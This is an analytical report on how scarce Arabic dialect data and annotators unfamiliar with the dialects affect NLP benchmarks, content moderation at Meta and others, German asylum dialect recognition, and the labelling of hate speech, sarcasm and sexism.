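Translated questions also cannot cover what people talk about only in dialect. A benchmark translated from American exam questions covers law and chemistry, but not Iraqi terms of address or Saudi ways of saying thank you. Alseelawi and Aljumaily wrote all their items from scratch for this reason. But such items have no exact MSA equivalent, so it is hard to separate the effect of dialect from the difficulty of the question.

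Test items written by a language model have a more serious weakness. Mohamed Eida and colleagues found a preference for Cairene in most models, so a synthetic "Egyptian" test could omit the forms that cause errors. The risk is greater if the system under test has also learned from synthetic dialect, as Jais 3 did, because the test would then be closer to its training data than to real speech. Artificial changes are more useful when researchers control them closely, as in the Sa'idi experiment, where swapping a few grammatical features usually lowered the models' accuracy only slightly.

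Developers could get some of the benefits of both approaches by reversing the usual direction of translation. Speakers would write questions in their own dialect, about subjects they discuss in it, and translators would put them into MSA. Any awkwardness from translation would be in the MSA version, so stilted wording could not explain a system's lower accuracy on the dialect version.

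## Allocative harm: lost posts, accounts and decisions

An accuracy gap causes allocative harm to speakers only when a person or a program acts on the system's mistakes. For example, if a platform's filter misreads a Moroccan joke and deletes it, the writer loses the post and its audience, and can eventually lose the account.

A system does allocative harm when it withholds a resource, an opportunity or a fair decision because of a mistake or an unfair rule, and the loss falls on a group. A platform that deletes a genuine call to murder takes an audience away from the writer without wronging anyone. Every moderation system also deletes some harmless posts in every language. Speakers of a dialect suffer an allocative harm as a group when this happens to them more often than to other people who post similar things.

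### From missing data to a loss

The claim that missing dialect data causes such losses has four links, and each needs its own evidence.

| Link | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| The system's training data contain little of the dialect | Counts of dialectal items in that system's data, not in Arabic data generally |
| The system therefore makes more mistakes in the dialect | Error rates on comparable items in several varieties, ideally before and after adding data |
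| The mistakes change decisions | Records of what the system flagged, what it did automatically and what human reviewers overruled |
| The decisions cost people something | Records of lost accounts, income, audience or legal status, and of what appeals restored |

Outside researchers can test the second link with benchmarks, at least for systems they can run. Platforms and governments hold most of the evidence for the other links and publish little of it.

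Errors at different stages of moderation also multiply. Suppose Palestinians and Egyptians each write 10,000 harmless posts, and a classifier wrongly flags 3 per cent of the Palestinian posts and 1 per cent of the Egyptian ones. The human reviewers who decide what to remove know Egyptian but not Palestinian Arabic, so they wrongly uphold 50 per cent of the Palestinian flags and 20 per cent of the Egyptian ones. As a result, 150 harmless Palestinian posts are removed, compared with 20 Egyptian ones.

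wrongful removals = harmless posts × share flagged × share of flags upheld

Palestinians lose 10,000 × 0.03 × 0.5 = 150 posts, and Egyptians lose 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.2 = 20. The classifier's error rate is three times as high for Palestinians, but they lose 7.5 times as many posts. If the reviewers knew Palestinian Arabic as well as they know Egyptian, Palestinians would lose 60 posts with the same classifier. Sending each text to someone who knows its variety and context (routing) can therefore reduce the harm even while data remain scarce.

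Scarce data can cause filters to miss abuse as well as wrongly remove posts. A filter trained without examples of a dialect's insults will leave them up, so the dialect's speakers lose protection from abuse.

### Whether a deleted post is a lost resource

Allocation usually refers to distributing scarce resources, such as jobs or loans. A deleted post does not go to someone else, and its writer can post again, so it is fair to doubt that someone who loses a single trivial post has lost a resource.

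The doubt is weaker when a deletion has further consequences. On Facebook and Instagram, a removal can add a strike to the writer's account. Strikes can make the account harder to find, lower its posts in other people's feeds or stop the owner from creating ads. Attention is scarce too, and its value depends on timing, so a journalist who films a police raid gains little if the platform restores the video a week later.

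Wrongly removing a post for terrorism often does representational harm as well as allocative harm. A notice that labels an ordinary Palestinian phrase as support for terrorism demeans the person who wrote it, even if the post stays up. By contrast, a platform that quietly reduces a post's reach takes away its audience without insulting anyone.

### BSR's review of May 2021

In May 2021, protests over the eviction of Palestinian families in East Jerusalem grew into fighting between Israel and Hamas. Palestinians complained that Facebook and Instagram were deleting their posts and restricting their accounts. The Oversight Board, which reviews moderation decisions by the platforms' owner, Meta, recommended an independent examination of moderation in Arabic and Hebrew. Meta commissioned one from the consultancy Business for Social Responsibility (BSR), whose report, BSR (2022), is the most detailed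 public account of what happened.

BSR interviewed Meta staff and people affected by the crisis, examined internal enforcement data and reviewed individual removals and account restrictions. Nobody had data on how many posts in Israel and Palestine broke the rules, so BSR could not work out how many Meta should have removed. BSR also judged the internal data too unreliable to publish in detail, so most of the review's findings come without figures.

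BSR found wrongful removals and missed violations in both languages. Wrongful enforcement was more common per user in Arabic, while Hebrew had more violations that Meta failed to remove. Some users accumulated strikes for harmless posts, which made those users less visible, and the strikes stayed on the accounts of those who had not appealed. BSR concluded that Meta's actions appeared to have harmed Palestinians' freedom of expression, freedom of assembly, political participation and right to non-discrimination.

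It is much weaker evidence about dialect. The per-user comparison adjusts for the number of Arabic and Hebrew speakers, but apparently not for how much they posted. If Palestinians wrote three times as many posts per person during the crisis, they would have three times as many posts wrongly removed per person at the same error rate. BSR also had no data on whether the two groups broke the rules equally often. More importantly, comparing Arabic with Hebrew cannot show whether posts in Palestinian Arabic fared worse than posts in Egyptian Arabic or MSA.

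BSR's wording on that question varies. In a list of causes for Meta to investigate, it says that Arabic classifiers "may have higher error rates for Palestinian Arabic". Later it calls them "likely less accurate" for Palestinian than for other dialects, because Palestinian Arabic is less common and because the classifiers learned from human reviewers' decisions, probably including their misunderstandings. Both reasons are plausible, but BSR published no error rate for any dialect.

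The finding on routing is that Meta may have sent posts to Arabic reviewers who did not know the dialect or the local context. Hebrew reviewers were much less likely to face this problem, since Hebrew is more standardised and most of its speakers live in one country.

### Causes other than dialect

Several of the problems that BSR identified would have occurred even if every Palestinian had written in MSA.

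| Cause | Effect | Relation to dialect |
|---|---|---|
| Rules on designated terrorist organisations | Meta restricted praise of groups such as Hamas, even for its work as the government of Gaza | The rules apply to praise in any variety |
| No Hebrew classifier for hostile speech | Meta detected potential violations at a much higher rate in Arabic than in Hebrew | The difference is between two languages |
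| A blocklist error | Searches did not show posts tagged #AlAqsa | The mosque has the same name in every variety |
| Up to ten times the usual number of cases on peak days | Meta did not have enough reviewers | The shortage affected Arabic and Hebrew |
| Two Instagram faults on 5 and 6 May | Stories lost reach | The faults were worldwide |

BSR attributed the higher detection rate in Arabic largely to the first two causes. Meta must obey US law on support for terrorist organisations, and the official lists focus disproportionately on groups that identify as Muslim. Palestinians are also more likely to mention a listed group, because Hamas governed Gaza and listed organisations had links to election candidates.

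The terrorism rules could still make a dialect gap more harmful. Meta punishes violations of these rules more severely than hate speech, so a reviewer who misunderstands a post does more damage to the account by mistaking it for praise of terrorism than for hate speech. The rules and the dialect gap can both contribute to the same wrongful removal, so such removals can't simply be divided between the two causes.

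The missing Hebrew classifier affected Arabic speakers differently, by leaving more Hebrew incitement online, some of it directed at them. A Hebrew classifier would make enforcement more equal between Arabic and Hebrew, but it would not restore removed Arabic posts.

The hashtag error happened because an outsourced worker copied terms from a US Treasury list that included the Al-Aqsa Brigade, an armed group. More Palestinian Arabic data would not have prevented it. Sissons (2022) wrote in Meta's public response, *An Independent Due Diligence Exercise into Meta's Human Rights Impact*, that expert teams now had to approve such keywords.

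BSR described the unequal effects on Palestinians and Arabic speakers as unintentional bias. Access Now, a digital-rights organisation, rejected that description because campaigners had warned Meta about the problem for years. The disagreement is about blame for the errors, which are the same either way. A company that knowingly neglected a dialect would bear more responsibility for them.

Meta could isolate the effect of dialect by running the same harmless messages, written in several dialects and in MSA, through one classifier under the same rules. Neither BSR's review nor Meta's later updates on it include such a comparison.

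### The leaked 77 per cent figure

According to internal Facebook documents that the former employee Frances Haugen disclosed in 2021, inoffensive Arabic posts were flagged as terrorist content 77 per cent of the time. Sources disagree about whether moderators or algorithms made these errors. *Facebook's language gaps weaken screening of hate, terrorism*, an Associated Press report carried by MPR News (2021), attributes them to moderators, most of whom it says were Moroccan and struggled with other dialects. *Facebook Is Everywhere; Its Moderation Is Nowhere Close* and *Linguistic Inequity in Facebook Content Moderation* attribute them to algorithms. A Facebook spokesperson said the figure was wrong and that the company had seen no evidence of such poor performance.

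The figure probably means that 77 per cent of the flagged posts were harmless. It cannot plausibly mean that Facebook flagged 77 per cent of all harmless Arabic posts, because that would have made the service unusable in Arabic. A system can produce this figure while wrongly flagging a much smaller share of harmless posts. Suppose 100 of 100,000 posts support terrorism. A system that catches 90 of them and wrongly flags 0.3 per cent of the rest will flag about 300 harmless posts, and 300 / 390 is 77 per cent.

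Whichever meaning is right, the published figure covers Arabic as a whole, so it cannot show that a dialect with little data fared worse than one with plenty. In one reported error, Facebook wrongly flagged a broadcaster's posts for promoting terrorism when they were criticising a cleric. That error involved Egyptian, the most researched Arabic dialect.

The same documents contain clearer evidence of material loss. Nearly half of the account closures that advertisers in the region appealed were mistakes by Facebook. Advertisers with a good case were probably more likely to appeal, so the error rate for all closures may have been lower. The available sources do not show how many of the mistakes involved language.

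### Meta's changes to routing

BSR made 21 recommendations. Meta agreed to implement ten and part of four more, began assessing six and declined one. It said its response did not mean it accepted BSR's findings. Meta (2022) listed routing by dialect among the six it was assessing, and mentioned hiring reviewers who speak a wider range of dialects.

BSR had also suggested assessing whether to build a "dialect-specific Arabic classifier", which could mean a filter that detects violations in, say, Palestinian Arabic. Meta instead described a program that would identify a post's dialect to help route it, and Meta (2023) marked the recommendation complete because it would add dialect identification to its systems. Better identification may get a post to the right reviewer, but it does not make the original filter less likely to flag a harmless Palestinian post.

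The 2023 update also contains Meta's best evidence that routing matters. After reviewing two years of data, which it did not publish, the company concluded that specialised routing would make its decisions on high-severity Arabic content more precise. A year later, Meta (2024) said that it had routed Arabic content "more appropriately" after the attacks of 7 October 2023, but that the dialect system was still unfinished.

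ARTICLE 19's *Israel and Palestine* (2024), a joint letter with 11 other organisations dated 30 October, criticised the delay. The signatories wrote that Meta was still removing too much Palestine-related content while hostile speech in Hebrew spread, and asked Meta for data and accuracy figures on its changes.

Meta launched its dialect system the following month. According to the company's final update (Meta, 2025), the system detects the dialect of a post and prioritises it for the moderators most likely to understand it. Meta expects this to reduce errors. The update gives no error rates from before or after the launch and does not list the dialects that the system recognises. The launch addressed ARTICLE 19's complaint about delay but not its request for evidence.

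Even if errors have fallen, Meta would need a controlled comparison to attribute the drop to routing posts to moderators who know the dialect, because it also relaxed its terrorism rules in 2024. It replaced a broad ban on "praise" with a narrower one on "glorification" and allowed more discussion of elections, peace agreements and human rights. The company could compare similar posts that did and did not go to such a moderator while the same rules were in force.

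The router will also make mistakes, since many written sentences fit several dialects. Some of these mistakes will be harmless. If a sentence is equally natural in Jordan and Palestine, a Jordanian moderator will probably understand its words, but may not understand a reference to a local political dispute.

### Who reviews whose posts

The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a US civil-liberties organisation, has studied the people who make these decisions. For *Moderating Maghrebi Arabic Content on Social Media*, Elswah (2024) interviewed 14 people: six current or former Arabic moderators, six current or former staff of Meta, Twitter, YouTube and TikTok, and two digital-rights advocates. The study also included five focus groups and a survey of 111 internet users in Tunisia, Morocco and Algeria.

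Moderators worked for outsourcing companies and received posts from anywhere in the Arab world, whatever their own dialect. One said that most mistakes came from not understanding the language. Speed may also have contributed. A TikTok moderator described reviewing about 170 videos a day, with 20 seconds to a minute to decide on each.

TikTok adapted some of its rules to groups of Arab countries, while Meta, X and YouTube mostly applied the same rules worldwide. TikTok's moderators had to remember, for example, that a woman in short sleeves was acceptable in a video from Tunisia but not in one from the Gulf. Even with these regional rules, they reviewed videos in dialects they found confusing.

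Many of the outsourcing companies' moderators work in Tunisia and Morocco. *Content Moderation in the Global South* (Elswah, Bhatia and Thakur, 2025) gives the example of a Tunisian moderator who has to review posts from the Gulf. Maghrebi speakers may therefore have a better chance than Gulf speakers of having their posts reviewed by a human who understands them, even though classifiers often have less Maghrebi data to learn from.

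About 41 per cent of the Maghrebi survey respondents said a platform had removed or restricted something they posted. Asked why, they most often chose political reasons, and relatively few thought the platform had not understood their language. These answers are guesses, since users can rarely see how a platform reached its decision. Someone whose political post is removed because a moderator misread a dialect word could easily mistake the error for censorship. The survey also took place during the war in Gaza, which participants associated with the heaviest restrictions they had experienced.

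Some errors that look like dialect problems come from a lack of cultural knowledge. Content creators told Elswah that Instagram instantly hid comments containing *Allahu akbar* ("God is the greatest"). People throughout the Arab world use the phrase in prayer and to express joy, so speakers of any dialect could have explained why a filter should not treat it as a sign of terrorism.

The 2025 study compared Maghrebi Arabic with Kiswahili, Tamil and Quechua, using 69 expert interviews and a survey of 562 frequent social media users. In the survey, 58 per cent of Tamil users reported a removal or restriction, compared with 42 per cent of Quechua users, 41 per cent of Maghrebi Arabic users and 22 per cent of Kiswahili users. All four languages have little training data, so scarcity alone cannot explain why the share was over two and a half times as high for Tamil as for Kiswahili. Some Quechua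 speakers switched to Quechua to say things they expected a platform to remove in Spanish, because moderators and filters often missed them.

Elswah and colleagues found one platform that matched moderators to users more closely. JamiiForums, a Tanzanian site, assigns Kiswahili posts to moderators according to each country's language and context. Its users seemed satisfied, but the site has only about three million users and relies mainly on human moderators, so its approach may not be practical for Facebook.

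The interviews are good evidence of how companies assign work, because moderators know which countries' posts they received and several independent accounts agree. But six moderators cannot represent a workforce of thousands, and people with bad experiences may have been more willing to talk, so the interviews are poor evidence of how often the resulting decisions were wrong. The surveys measure what users remember and believe, not the share of their posts that a platform wrongly removed. Estimating that share would require taking a random sample of removed posts and having reviewers who speak each post's dialect judge it again without knowing the original decision.

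### Dialect recognition in German asylum cases

Germany's Federal Office for Migration and Refugees has used dialect recognition since 2017, mainly for asylum seekers without a passport. An applicant describes a picture over the telephone for about two minutes, and the software estimates the probability that the speech belongs to each dialect it can recognize. The result goes into the applicant's file.

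The federal government described the system to parliament in *Einsatz von Dialekterkennungssoftware im Bundesamt für Migration und Flüchtlinge* (Bundesregierung, 2022). The software had five Arabic models, trained on 6,680 recordings for Levantine, 1,968 for Egyptian, 1,823 for Maghrebi, 1,812 for Gulf and 1,158 for Iraqi. It had no model for Sudanese or Yemeni Arabic, although the office used it on people from Sudan and Yemen. When speech fit none of its models, the software returned "other dialect".

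The government put the recognition rate for Arabic dialects at about 80 per cent from 2017 to 2020 and about 85 per cent in 2022. The next answer, *Einsatz von IT-Assistenzsystemen und Künstlicher Intelligenz im Bundesamt für Migration und Flüchtlinge* (Bundesregierung, 2023), gives about 87 per cent. At that rate, the software failed to recognise the right dialect in about 13 per cent of the tests, although the government says that no "error rate" exists because the software's result is only a hint. Neither answer gives separate rates for the five Arabic dialects.

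The 2022 answer shows how often the software's report supported the origin applicants gave. The figures cover people applying in person for the first time without a passport.

| Nationality | Report supported the applicant, 2021 | First half of 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Moroccan | 95.5% | 97.0% |
| Algerian | 92.3% | 95.8% |
| Iraqi | 88.4% | 84.9% |
| Syrian | 69.1% | 70.7% |
| Egyptian | 66.7% | 59.4% |
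| Sudanese | 53.8% | 29.4% |
| Yemeni | 91.3% | 27.8% |

These are not accuracy rates, because an unsupportive report may be correct. Some applicants lie about where they come from, and they have more reason to claim to be Syrian than Moroccan if Syrians are more likely to receive protection. Some Syrians also grew up speaking Kurdish, for which the office had no model. This could help explain why Syrians did worse than Moroccans even though Levantine had by far the most recordings.

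The low 2022 figures for Sudanese and Yemeni applicants are what one would expect from software without models for their dialects, but the high 2021 figure for Yemenis does not fit that explanation. The Yemeni percentages would match counts of 21 out of 23 and 5 out of 18, so the groups may have been small, but a fall that large is still unlikely to be due to chance. The office first retrained its models in 2021, which may have changed how they classified Yemeni speech.

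A simple calculation shows why the errors matter. In the first half of 2023, 19 per cent of reports did not support the applicant. Suppose the software wrongly contradicts 13 per cent of truthful applicants and correctly contradicts everyone who lies. If *f* is the share who lie:

0.13 × (1 − f) + f = 0.19

This gives an *f* of about 7 per cent, so truthful applicants would account for 0.13 × 0.93 / 0.19, or nearly two-thirds, of the unsupportive reports. The calculation is only illustrative, because the test rate may not hold for real applicants and the 2023 reports also include speakers of Dari and Farsi.

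The result officially has no value as proof. Officers use it to prepare questions for the asylum hearing, where they must give the applicant a chance to explain any contradiction. If serious doubts about nationality remain, the office can in exceptional cases order a separate language analysis, but it does not count these analyses. Because the software cannot recognise Sudanese Arabic, a truthful Sudanese applicant may face the disadvantage of extra questions. Neither government answer shows that anyone lost an asylum claim as a result.

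Finding out would require comparing decisions on similar applicants, some with supportive reports and some with unsupportive ones. In 2022 the government said it was arranging for a German university to help study the software. The members of parliament who asked the 2023 questions knew of no such evaluation by then. Mrkaja (2025), in *KI-Einsatz beim BAMF*, criticised the office's digital tools as expensive, error-prone and seldom helpful.

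### The 2017 arrest

In another well-known case, the Israeli newspaper Haaretz reported in October 2017 that police had arrested a Palestinian construction worker over a Facebook post. He had posted a photo of himself beside a bulldozer with a caption that meant "good morning". Facebook's automatic translation turned it into "attack them" in Hebrew and "hurt them" in English. No Arabic-speaking officer read the caption before the arrest, and the police released him after several hours of questioning. The role of dialect in the mistranslation is unclear.

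A mistranslation led to the man's detention for those hours, an unusually direct example of a language system's error causing a material loss. The caption was a colloquial greeting, so a shortage of Palestinian text in the training data could have caused the error. But the word differs by only one letter from a verb meaning "slaughter", and a system trained on plenty of dialect data might still have confused them. Facebook apologised for the mistake but did not publish a technical explanation, so the cause remains unknown. An officer who could read Arabic would have prevented the arrest in either case.

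## Annotators who do not speak the dialect they label

Many of the people who label Arabic data do not speak the dialect they are labeling. *Estimating the Level of Dialectness Predicts Interannotator Agreement in Multi-dialect Arabic Datasets* (Keleg, Magdy and Goldwater, 2024) describes the common practice of recruiting native Arabic speakers without regard to dialect and assigning them sentences at random. A dataset built this way can contain thousands of real Levantine posts and still misrepresent Levantine Arabic, because its labels record how speakers of other dialects read the posts.

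A Moroccan annotator might misread the Levantine wish for good health as "go to hell" and label it as abuse. A filter trained on that label learns to flag the phrase no matter who writes it. If the same annotators also labelled the test set, the filter scores higher when it repeats their mistake.

Most projects have several people label each item and keep the majority answer. This helps only if the annotators make different mistakes. If three people each misread 20 per cent of posts independently, at least two of them will be wrong about the same post in

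3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 10.4 per cent

of cases, so voting roughly halves the errors. If all three grew up with the same dialect, they will tend to misread the same phrases, and voting will correct far fewer of them.

### The Facebook experiment

In a position paper on annotating varieties of Arabic, Bergman and Diab (2022) compared outsiders' and insiders' labels on Facebook content. They sampled about 3,000 items from each of ten countries: Algeria, Egypt, Iraq, Lebanon, Libya, Morocco, Saudi Arabia, Sudan, Syria and Yemen. The items came from a collection made for testing hate-speech classifiers and were all in Arabic script, which excludes Arabizi.

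Annotators living in Morocco had already labelled the items. The researchers sorted the items by country, mainly by IP address, and gave each country's queue to experts with native fluency and local knowledge. The experts first identified each item's variety and country so that the researchers could discard items that did not belong. The experts then followed fixed content guidelines to label the remaining items "delete" if hateful or "ignore" if benign.

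Measured against the experts' labels, the annotators in Morocco were most accurate on Moroccan content, at 87 per cent. They were also significantly more lenient towards Moroccan content than towards content from any other country except Saudi Arabia.

The Saudi exception may be weak evidence of how people in Morocco regard Saudis. Experts judged that 74 per cent of the Arabic items in the Saudi queue were not Saudi, possibly because so many migrants live in the country. Going by the published percentages, only about 350 items remained, compared with almost 2,400 for Iraq, so the Saudi estimate is much less precise. The Saudi set also had the largest share of MSA, 31 per cent, which annotators in Morocco should have understood as well as anyone. The MSA share cannot be the whole explanation, because the Algerian set was 27 per cent MSA and was not an exception.

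### Measuring strictness

Counting deletions would not show whether annotators are strict, because a country with more hateful posts should have more deletions. Signal detection theory avoids this problem. As Stanislaw and Todorov (1999) explain in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, it applies whenever people have to tell two types of stimuli apart, and it separates how well they do so from how readily they give one of the answers.

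Let H be the share of hateful posts that annotators delete and F the share of benign posts that they delete. The textbook measure of their decision threshold is:

c = −0.5 × [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, measured in standard deviations from the mean, so z(0.5) is 0, z(0.8) is 0.84 and z(0.1) is −1.28. A higher *c* means that annotators need more evidence before they delete a post, so they are more lenient. The measure d′ = z(H) − z(F) measures how well they distinguish hateful posts from benign ones.

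| | Moroccan posts | Iraqi posts |
|---|---|---|
| Hateful posts deleted (H) | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Benign posts deleted (F) | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Threshold (c) | 0.22 | −0.38 |
| Ability to tell them apart (d′) | 2.12 | 1.81 |

These annotators are stricter with Iraqi posts than with Moroccan ones. They catch more of the hate but delete three times the share of harmless posts, and they are slightly worse at judging Iraqi posts. Their accuracy depends on how many of the posts are hateful. If half are, they label 85 per cent of Moroccan posts and 80 per cent of Iraqi posts correctly. If a tenth are, the figures are 89 and 72 per cent.

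Bergman and Diab used a related method. They modelled benign and hateful content as two overlapping bell curves, estimated each country's threshold from the annotators' decisions, and subtracted the threshold for all countries combined. A higher value again means more leniency.

### Misunderstanding or harshness towards outsiders

Bergman and Diab offer two explanations for the leniency towards Moroccan content. The annotators may have recognised the sarcasm and idioms that made Moroccan posts harmless, and missed them in posts from elsewhere. Or they may have understood the foreign posts well enough but given the benefit of the doubt only to people like themselves.

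In principle, misunderstanding should lower d′, while harshness should lower *c* and leave d′ unchanged. But an annotator who doesn't understand a post may delete it to be safe, so misunderstanding can lower *c* as well. The high accuracy on Moroccan content fits misunderstanding, but excessive strictness would also reduce accuracy on content from other countries. Showing the same annotators an MSA paraphrase of each foreign post, still marked with its country, could separate the two explanations. If they were just as strict with the paraphrases, dialect would not be the reason.

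The difference matters because leniency can also be a fault. Bergman and Diab acknowledge that the leniency, taken alone, could be a reason to stop people reviewing their own variety. They reject that conclusion because the annotators in Morocco also agreed most with the country experts on Moroccan posts. This answer is reasonable but incomplete, since the Moroccan experts may share the annotators' blind spots. If both groups excuse a form of abuse that its targets find hateful, both groups' labels are still treated as correct in the experiment.

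### Experts who disagree with one another

The experiment treats the experts' labels as the ground truth, but agreement between experts ranged from 64 per cent for Egyptian content to 92 per cent for Moroccan. With only two possible labels, 64 per cent is low. If one Egyptian expert's labels were scored against another's, about a third would be marked wrong.

Some of Morocco's lead in accuracy could therefore come from its more consistent expert labels. A fairer test would compare the outsiders' accuracy in each country with the experts' own agreement there. For Morocco, the outsiders' 87 per cent accuracy is only five points below the experts' 92 per cent agreement. Bergman and Diab give no accuracy figures for the other nine countries, including Egypt and Yemen, so nobody can make the same comparison there. They did have several experts adjudicate items to check quality, which probably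 made the final labels more consistent than the raw agreement suggests.

The finding about strictness has a similar weakness. If Egyptian experts tolerate more than Moroccan experts, annotators who apply one standard to all posts will look strict on Egyptian posts. The experiment is good evidence that labels depend on who assigns them and that posts from the annotators' country of residence fared better, but it is weaker evidence about how many of the other labels were mistakes.

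### Sarcasm and dialect familiarity

Researchers can avoid relying on experts by asking writers to label their own sentences. In *The Effect of Arabic Dialect Familiarity on Data Annotation*, Abu Farha and Magdy (2022) used 1,400 sentences, 200 of them sarcastic, and say the labels came from the people who wrote them. Keleg and colleagues describe the other 1,200 as tweets from an earlier dataset, so the writers may have labelled only the sarcastic ones. Twenty-two crowdworkers then labelled the sentences for sarcasm and dialect, with five workers labelling each sentence.

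The table gives each group's F1 score for finding the sarcastic sentences. The number of annotators who grew up speaking each dialect is in brackets.

| Variety of the text | Sarcastic sentences | Egyptian (11) | Levantine (6) | Gulf (1) | Maghrebi (4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egyptian | 131 of 520 | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.58 |
| Levantine | 22 of 168 | 0.43 | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.39 |
| Gulf | 10 of 176 | 0.27 | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.22 |
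| Maghrebi | 21 of 54 | 0.53 | 0.74 | 0.60 | 0.74 |
| MSA | 16 of 482 | 0.19 | 0.31 | 0.42 | 0.31 |

Abu Farha and Magdy conclude that annotators do better on their own dialect and recommend recruiting native speakers. Part of their evidence is a comparison of each group's F1 scores for detecting sarcasm across the dialects. Three of the four groups scored highest on Egyptian or on their own dialect, while the Levantine speakers scored highest on Maghrebi. But a high F1 is easier to get when sarcasm is common, so someone who labelled every sentence sarcastic would score 0.56 on the Maghrebi sentences and 0.11 on the Gulf ones.

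Comparing different annotators on the same sentences avoids that problem, and native speakers showed no clear advantage in this comparison. Levantine speakers did better than Egyptians on Egyptian text and equalled Maghrebi speakers on Maghrebi text. On Gulf text, the Gulf and Levantine speakers scored about 0.4, and the Egyptian and Maghrebi speakers scored much lower. This suggests that annotators can sometimes label a neighbouring dialect well, but not a distant one. However, the evidence rests on ten sarcastic sentences and a single Gulf annotator.

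The dialect labels are more worrying, because Egyptian annotators labelled more than half of the Levantine, Gulf, Maghrebi and MSA sentences Egyptian, and the Gulf speaker labelled 58 per cent of the Levantine sentences Gulf. Some of these labels are defensible, since many written sentences are natural in several dialects, but not all of them can be. Annotators who mistake a sentence for their own dialect have no reason to skip it or ask for help.

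Annotators' self-reported familiarity with a dialect did not reliably predict how well they labelled it. Maghrebi speakers who said they were familiar with Levantine scored 0.29 on Levantine sarcasm, compared with 0.41 for those who said they were not. The 0.29 score comes from only 30 labels, so the reversal may be due to chance.

### Whether dialectal sentences cause more disagreement

If annotators struggle with dialects they don't speak, those assigned at random should disagree more as sentences become more dialectal. Keleg and colleagues tested this on 15 sets of labels from public datasets. They used ALDi to score each sentence's dialectness from 0 to 1, grouped the sentences into ten bands by score, and calculated the share in each band on which all the annotators agreed.

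Twelve of the datasets concerned sentiment, sarcasm, stance, offensive language or speech acts. In eight of them, annotators were clearly less likely to all agree on a label as the text became more dialectal. One of these contained about 15,000 YouTube comments labelled for hate speech by an Iraqi, an Egyptian and a Libyan, so at least two of the three were mostly reading dialects other than their own.

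Agreement fell most consistently for sentences that the majority labelled neutral, inoffensive or not sarcastic. Annotators have to understand all of a comment to agree that it is harmless, but they can label it offensive after recognising a single insult. All three annotators marked one strongly dialectal comment as hate speech, perhaps because it contained the standard Arabic for "you insect". Such cues do not always work. In another comment, the writer used to like the singer Ricky Martin but now finds him disgusting, yet one of three annotators labelled it positive.

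The other four sets did not show the same clear decline. In ArSAS, a collection of tweets, agreement on sentiment fell only weakly as dialectness increased, and agreement on speech acts rose. Almost all of its tweets were either assertions or expressions of feeling. The assertions were mostly in MSA, so annotators may have treated dialect as a sign that a tweet expressed a feeling. Two sets of offensive comments also did not fit the pattern. Keleg later discussed one of them, MPOLD, as an anomaly alongside ArSAS.

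In the three sets where annotators had to name the dialect, they agreed more on strongly dialectal sentences, because these contain more clues. Where MSA was a possible answer, they also agreed strongly on sentences with almost no dialect, and agreed least on those in between.

These results have three limits. First, three annotators who do not speak the dialect can agree on the same misreading, so agreement does not show that a label is accurate. Second, most of the datasets do not record the annotators' dialects, so the disagreement may have another cause. People may use more dialect when they write about emotional or contentious things, which would divide native speakers too. Third, the ALDi model learned from ratings by randomly assigned annotators, so its scores may be partly affected by the problem it is being used to detect.

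A dataset published in November 2026 helps with the second limit because only native speakers labelled it. A comment's ALDi score was not significantly correlated with whether the annotators disagreed about it, with correlations ranging from −0.03 to 0.09. This is consistent with dialectness causing disagreement mainly among outsiders, although the dataset covers a different task and the check used fewer than 500 comments per dialect.

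### Native speakers judging sexism

*What Majority Labels Hide* (Bazaid and Zubiaga, 2026) introduced MuDAS, a dataset of 6,731 YouTube comments, with 2,257 in Saudi Arabic, 2,149 in Egyptian and 2,325 in Moroccan. Three native speakers of each dialect judged whether each comment in that dialect was sexist and checked whether it was in their dialect. The researchers dropped 739 comments that fewer than two of the three recognised as their dialect.

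Recruiting annotators took several attempts. In a first pilot, the researchers selected people only by country of residence, and some participants' labels differed markedly from everyone else's. One of those participants had a different nationality. Another had the right nationality but had been born outside the region and still lived there, which a residence check should have caught. The researchers then required nationality, country of birth and current residence to match. Bergman and Diab also described their annotators in Morocco by residence, so some of those annotators may not have grown up speaking Moroccan Arabic.

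The nine people who labelled MuDAS often disagreed with each other, even though they were careful. Each was right at least 95 per cent of the time on hidden test items with clear answers, and when they saw a comment again in a later batch, they gave the same answer in about 93 per cent of cases.

| Annotators who called the comment sexist | Saudi | Egyptian | Moroccan |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.8% | 50.4% | 37.1% |
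| One | 19.5% | 15.1% | 13.6% |
| Two | 18.3% | 14.5% | 21.2% |
| Three | 24.4% | 20.1% | 28.0% |

The annotators disagreed on about a third of the comments. Since they knew the dialect and labelled the clear cases well, most of these disagreements probably reflect different views of what counts as sexist. Matching annotators to dialects can prevent misreadings, but it will not produce a single correct answer when a community is divided on the question.

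The Egyptians agreed with one another most in MuDAS, while the Egyptian experts in the Facebook experiment agreed least. The two studies measured agreement differently, but this difference in results suggests that consistency depends more on the task and the annotators chosen than on the dialect.

### What a majority label discards

Most datasets would reduce each of these comments to one label. A comment that two of three annotators call sexist then gets the same label as one that all three call sexist, and a model is marked wrong if its answer matches the third annotator's. The strongest models that Bazaid and Zubiaga tested were wrong on 30 to 45 per cent of the divided comments, compared with 9 to 23 per cent of the unanimous ones. Many of the errors on divided comments match the dissenting annotator's label.

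A single score also hid the kinds of mistakes the models made. GPT-5.6 Terra, a general-purpose OpenAI model, reached a Macro-F1 of 0.80 on the combined test set. AraBERT, a much smaller Arabic model trained on the annotators' labels, reached 0.77. Between 71 and 86 per cent of GPT-5.6 Terra's errors were harmless comments that it labelled sexist. Its instructions included the annotators' definition of sexism, but it still often flagged religious advice. One example was an Egyptian woman's comment that the hijab is an obligation for Muslim women and not a choice, which all three Egyptian annotators considered harmless.

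AraBERT and a similar model, MARBERT, tended to miss sexism that contained no obvious insult. Both failed to flag a Saudi comment that a wife's duty is obedience and raising children. Bazaid and Zubiaga describe the two kinds of model as erring in opposite directions, which is true of the comments they labeled differently. Overall, though, about half of the smaller models' errors were false alarms.

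The contrast shows how annotators' judgements pass into a model. AraBERT and MARBERT were trained on labels from people who mostly did not regard advice about modesty as sexist, and the models came to classify it the same way. GPT-5.6 Terra applied a different standard. We can't tell from the data which standard is better, but a platform that switched to a model with the other standard would change what its users may say about religion and women, with hardly any change in its reported score.

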